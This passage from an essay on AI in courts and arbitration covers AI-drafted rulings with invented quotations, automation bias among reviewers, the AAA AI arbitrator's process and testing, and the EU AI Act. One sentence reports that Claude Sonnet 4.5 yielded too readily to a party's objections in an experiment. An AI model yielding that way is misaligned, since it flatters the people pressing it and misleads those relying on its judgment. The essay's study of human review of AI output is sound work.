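A later order, in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, could matter more because it concerns an expert's method. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes had used an AI program to narrow down the defendants' documents. A magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over her prompts and queries, reasoning that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery". The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). If it stands, opponents could discover that an expert's search missed most of the documents, the flaw Ho and Martin found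 in the agent that read public comments.

Prompts can also show whether the expert chose the conclusion first. After a fatal explosion in Houston, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer to write a report on its standard of care. During his deposition, the questioning of a witness before trial, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M. No court had ordered him to produce the history, and the jury may have had other reasons for its verdict.

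Writing style is much less useful for telling whether an expert used AI. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert's increased use of em dashes showed she had used AI, and the court called this evidence "unimpressive".

### Hearing an opinion and deciding a case

A judge can admit an expert's opinion without endorsing it. Courts often admit two experts who contradict each other, because both can use respectable methods even though at least one must be wrong, and the jury then has to choose between them. An AI judge would have to make that choice itself, so meeting the requirements of Rule 702 would not show that it chooses well.

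The required level of proof is also low. A judge who thought an AI system's damages estimates had a 60% chance of being reliable could admit one of them, and the jury could still give it little weight. But a 60% chance would be far too low to justify letting the same system decide every damages claim in a state.

In Daubert, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and jury instructions to deal with "shaky but admissible evidence". Suppose 100 wrong expert opinions get past the judge and these safeguards defeat 60 of them. The other 40 may affect verdicts. If an AI judge issued the same 100 opinions as rulings, all of them would take effect unless an appeal court intervened.

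The later safeguards often failed in the hair cases, where many defendants had no expert of their own and jurors trusted the FBI. Furman reports that the committee also worries about cross-examining AI evidence, since there may be no witness who can answer for it. The committee's draft note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. But an opponent can test a machine in ways that don't work on a person, such as asking it the same question several times. The judge in *Weber* did this. Litigants before an AI judge would need the same opportunity, along with a human who could set the ruling aside if the answers changed.

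## AI-drafted rulings and AI arbitrators in use

Courts and arbitration bodies that use AI mostly have it summarize the papers or draft the ruling, and the ruling binds nobody until a judge or arbitrator issues it. This protects litigants only if someone finds the errors before it is issued. In 2025, two American federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained AI errors.

### A securities ruling with invented quotations

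On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* that let shareholders continue their suit accusing a drug company of misleading them. It stayed on the public docket for three weeks, until the company's lawyers sent the judge a list of errors in the opinion on July 22.

Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated the list in a letter to Neals. The opinion quoted the company as saying that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing" and had the controls it needed for approval, but the cited sources contained no such statements. The opinion also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that do not contain them. For some of the cases it cited, it reported that the court had refused to dismiss the claim when the court had dismissed it.

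The invented company statements were probably the worst of these errors, because a securities fraud case depends heavily on what the company told investors. The misreported outcomes are closer to the flaw in the brooch opinion, because the cases exist but were decided the other way.

Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but an early draft reached the docket before any of this review, so the case does not show that judges overlook errors when they check a draft carefully. Lawyers for the losing side found the errors. Like Ms Reed's barrister, they had a good reason to open the sources.

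Neals removed the opinion the day after he received the letter. His replacement opinion of August 19 again let the suit continue, although much of the original opinion's support was false. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but the footnote does not mention false quotations or AI. Neals has since put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. His citation-checking tool also contains AI, so his law clerks have instructions to verify its work.

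Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar explanation for a temporary restraining order he had issued in July. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it, and the draft had not gone through the usual review. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before Wingate sees it, and his staff print every cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it to the final draft. Staff would discover an invented case when they tried to print it, but someone would have to read the printout to catch a misdescribed one.

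### Appeals in India and Italy

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, India, rejected objections to a surveyor's report in a property dispute, citing four judgments that an AI tool had made up. The Andhra Pradesh High Court upheld the order. It accepted that the judge had acted in good faith, and reasoned that the false citations did not matter if the judge had applied the correct legal principles. But in February 2026, India's Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not just an error.

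The High Court had a point, because a party who would have lost anyway has suffered less than one who should have won. But the trial judge's citations gave no reason to think the principles were correct. The High Court had to confirm them itself, and could do so only because someone appealed.

In the Italian case, a judge who hears minor civil cases in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply in a ruling against a local company. According to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*, the chatbot had offered to phrase a paragraph as a court would, following the chosen approach. The Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the ruling in 2026, finding that traces of a chatbot did not prove that the judge had let it interpret the law, assess the evidence or make the decision. The company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court.

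The fragment partly supports the Court of Appeal, because it suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach and wanted help with the wording. It also suggests that the judge did not read the ruling closely before issuing it, and a judge who misses a stray chatbot message could easily miss a misstated precedent. A judge can decide a case personally and still issue false reasons for the decision, so knowing who decided is not enough to establish whether the opinion is sound.

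### How many judges use AI, and for what

In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, published in 2026, more than 60% said they had used at least one of a list of popular AI tools in their judicial work. About 22% used AI daily or weekly, Daniel Wu reports in the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. With 112 responses, the share of all federal judges who use AI that often could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%, even if the respondents were typical. Because the figures are shares of judges, they don't show how many opinions contain AI-written text.

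Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, has AI produce a timeline of each case before a hearing. This takes seconds, compared with up to an hour for a law clerk. He also has it search the evidence for particular kinds of statement, such as potentially discriminatory remarks in an age discrimination case. Like the agent that searched the public comments on environmental reviews, a tool used this way can miss something without any sign of the omission in its answer.

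The legal research companies LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. In a 2024 Stanford study, their products made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The companies told Wu that the tools have improved significantly since then and link to their sources so users can check the answers.

Los Angeles County is testing Learned Hand, a tool for judges that summarizes motions, drafts tentative rulings, and can imitate a judge's style from writing samples. Half a dozen civil judges have access to it in a pilot that runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The company says courts in ten states already use the software. Michigan's Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal.

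A feature called "Deep Verify" compares every sentence of a draft with the authorities cited and provides links to them. This addresses the flaw in the brooch opinion, and a judge can confirm the result by following the links. Court officials require judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it. California's rules only require judges to consider telling the parties that they used the tool, so a losing party may not know to look for the errors that AI typically makes.

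### Whether a draft sways the judge who reviews it

The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling written before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences" the position the judge takes. He was describing drafts by human clerks, and he expects AI drafts to have the same effect. A Los Angeles judge who is not in the pilot agreed, and thinks a draft becomes the reference point for later decisions even if the judge does not adopt it.

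There is good evidence that judges can be influenced by something they reject. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much they would award a man seriously injured by a truck with faulty brakes. Some of the judges first had to rule on a plainly hopeless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that type of case in federal court. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion. Similarly, a judge who rewrites half of an AI draft could still give its figures or framing too much weight.

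Rodriguez and two state judges who spoke to Wu said they decide first and then use AI to draft the ruling. This keeps the draft from influencing the decision but, as Re warned, the judge loses the chance to discover a bad decision while writing it up. A judge could reduce both risks by writing down a provisional result and the main reason for it, then asking the tool for the best opinion for the other side.

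### Experiments on people who review AI output

Experiments outside the courts have measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
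|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If every mistaken rating followed the wrong suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists accepted about 80% of both right and wrong suggestions, so their agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists accepted 82% of the right suggestions and at most 54% of the wrong ones, so their agreement was weak evidence. It therefore seems risky for a court to have its most junior staff check AI drafts.

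A convincing text can also mislead professionals who have all the evidence they need. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had the company's financial data and interview notes, which a careful reader could combine to find the right answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also briefly trained to use it. Graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly even when the answer was wrong. A panel in a Henry Test that missed the error would probably have preferred the AI users' recommendations too.

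As AI drafts improve, reviewers might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because they get used to finding nothing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers of legal drafts behaved the same way, they would miss 35 flawed drafts in a batch of 1,000 if 500 were flawed, and 3 if 10 were flawed. The better program would still do much less harm overall, but reviewers' success at catching a poor program's errors would not reliably predict what share of a good program's errors they would catch.

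These experiments did not involve judges reviewing draft opinions. A judge has more time than a radiologist with a stack of images, and the parties point out in their briefs what they think is wrong with the other side's case. But a draft opinion includes reasons to agree with it, unlike a mammogram suggestion, which is only a category.

### How the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works

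In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court, and courts will usually enforce the award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest arbitration organizations, introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without live witnesses. By December 2026 it also handled commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties have to agree to use it.

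The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), together with the description of the process in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out these steps:

1. The claimant files the claim online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process and may file a brief response.
2. The two sides take turns to submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, normally with ten business days for each submission.
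3. The AI summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then writes a timeline and an overview of the case and its key issues, and the parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias, and the association then removes that person.
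5. The human arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI analyzes the issues, and the human arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties' confirmation in step 3 is a meaningful check on the AI's reading of their arguments, because a contractor knows what its own invoice was for and will lose money if the AI misreads it. In this respect the process is better than an ordinary lawsuit, since few judges show the parties a summary of their arguments before ruling.

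But the parties check only what they submitted and what the case is about. They do not see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the analysis misstates a precedent or overlooks a contract clause, only the human arbitrator can notice in time. The American Arbitration Association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies before issuing the award (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*).

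The losing party sees the full reasoning only when the award is final. For ten business days it can ask the human arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision. American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or bias, but ordinarily not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The company in *CorMedix* could point out the false quotations and get a new opinion within a month. A company that found the same errors in one of these awards might have no remedy. Because the association keeps cases confidential, outsiders could not easily learn of the errors.

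The association could fix much of this by showing the parties the draft award and giving them a few days to point out factual and legal errors. Their objections should go to the human arbitrator rather than back to the program, which might yield to them too easily, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Suttle and Lillis's experiment.

### How the system was tested

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on the reasoning in more than 1,500 construction awards and calibrated it with human arbitrators, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Past awards are a sensible source, but they show what arbitrators decided, which is not always what the contract and the law required. If the arbitrators shared a habit, as the judges in the South Dakota car-accident case seem to have, the system could learn it.

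Most of the figures the association has announced concern time and money. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that arbitrators in the tests got through case materials 30% to 50% faster. This may be because the system organized the documents well, or because the arbitrators read less of them. Planting mistakes in the drafts and counting how many the arbitrators found could have distinguished the two.

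The association advertises awards 20% to 25% sooner and savings of at least 35%. In February 2026, for the article *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it gave Bloomberg Government a larger estimate of the time saved, 40% to 50%, with awards taking 30–45 days instead of 60–75. The association's December 2026 web page attributes the advertised figures to "early results". But the association had published the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they are not results from real cases.

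As of March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not produced an award, partly because both parties have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The system's expansion into commercial disputes shows that the association has confidence in it, but does not show how accurate the awards are. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 article on the association's site, supports the experiment but accepts that courts could adopt AI judges only with proof that they get the "right" result.

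The makers of Arbitrus.ai, a competing AI arbitrator, assessed the quality of its decisions by having it decide 100 hypothetical disputes and grading the opinions themselves. Those grades are more relevant to a court than a figure for days saved, but the graders had an interest in the result and may have missed the same errors the system did. Even a perfect score from independent graders on 100 disputes would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Volokh's suggested test, in which opposing groups agree on the answers in advance, would give much stronger evidence.

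The AAA also sells the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's submission. It could help parties settle weak claims early. It also lets a party test different versions of its argument before filing, and Volokh thought this kind of repeated testing might reveal wording that wins for no good legal reason. A large company with many similar disputes would benefit most.

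The human's role is narrower in a Canadian service for small claims, launched in August 2026 by ADR Chambers, a dispute resolution company in Toronto. The AI makes the legal and factual findings and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that "the reasoning is sound" (ADR Chambers, 2026). The process takes less than two months for a fixed fee. Human review has to be quick to keep the fee low, but confirming that the reasoning is sound means checking its premises against the documents and the law, which is most of the work of deciding a small case.

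### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar systems used in arbitration if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are excluded. The Act's introductory text adds that AI may support judges but that humans must still make the final decision.

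Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and tell users what it is. They will also have to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act therefore requires a form of verification as well as human review. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

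Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision about how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. Italian judges may use AI only for preparatory work, according to the Polish news site Interia, which UA.News cites. The Cagliari judgment shows how hard such a rule is to enforce, since even chatbot-written text in a ruling did not prove that the judge had delegated anything.

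In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, an American claimant asked a federal court to set aside an AAA award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The claimant alleged that the arbitrator wanted to finish before a trip, that he issued a 29-page award soon after the last briefs, and that the award mentioned facts outside the record. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* explains that the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the allegation. Comparing the award with the record would show whether it mentioned outside facts, but it is much harder for a losing party to prove that the arbitrator left the reasoning to AI.

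### Human review as persuasion with one reader

"A human reviewed it" can mean that the draft convinced a qualified reader or that someone checked its reasoning. If an arbitrator reads the draft, finds it convincing and signs, it has met the persuasion standard with only one reader. This test is weaker than Volokh's contest in most ways, because the arbitrator knows the source, has a deadline and sees no competing opinion. The arbitrator does have the parties' documents, which Volokh's panel might not, but this is an advantage only if the arbitrator consults them.

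Reviewing a draft verifies it only when the reviewer compares it with something other than their own impression of it. Wingate's printed cases let a reviewer check the precedents, and in the AAA process the parties check the summaries by correcting them. The person signing could also record which authorities and exhibits they opened, because a signature alone does not show a party which parts of the award nobody checked.

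Even a conscientious reviewer may not know how many errors they miss. A court could find out by occasionally adding drafts with planted errors to the reviewer's queue and withdrawing them before they reach the parties. If the reviewer caught 12 of 20, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow that range to about 50% to 69%. The planted errors should include misdescribed precedents and missing facts as well as invented cases.

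According to the AAA article, human arbitrators are likely to be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true for the first few dozen awards, but it is less likely by the thousandth, after a long run of drafts with nothing obviously wrong. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI already trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Regular users may have learned that the tools are reliable, or people who already trusted AI may use it more. Repeating the test with planted errors after a year would show whether their greater trust had made them less careful.
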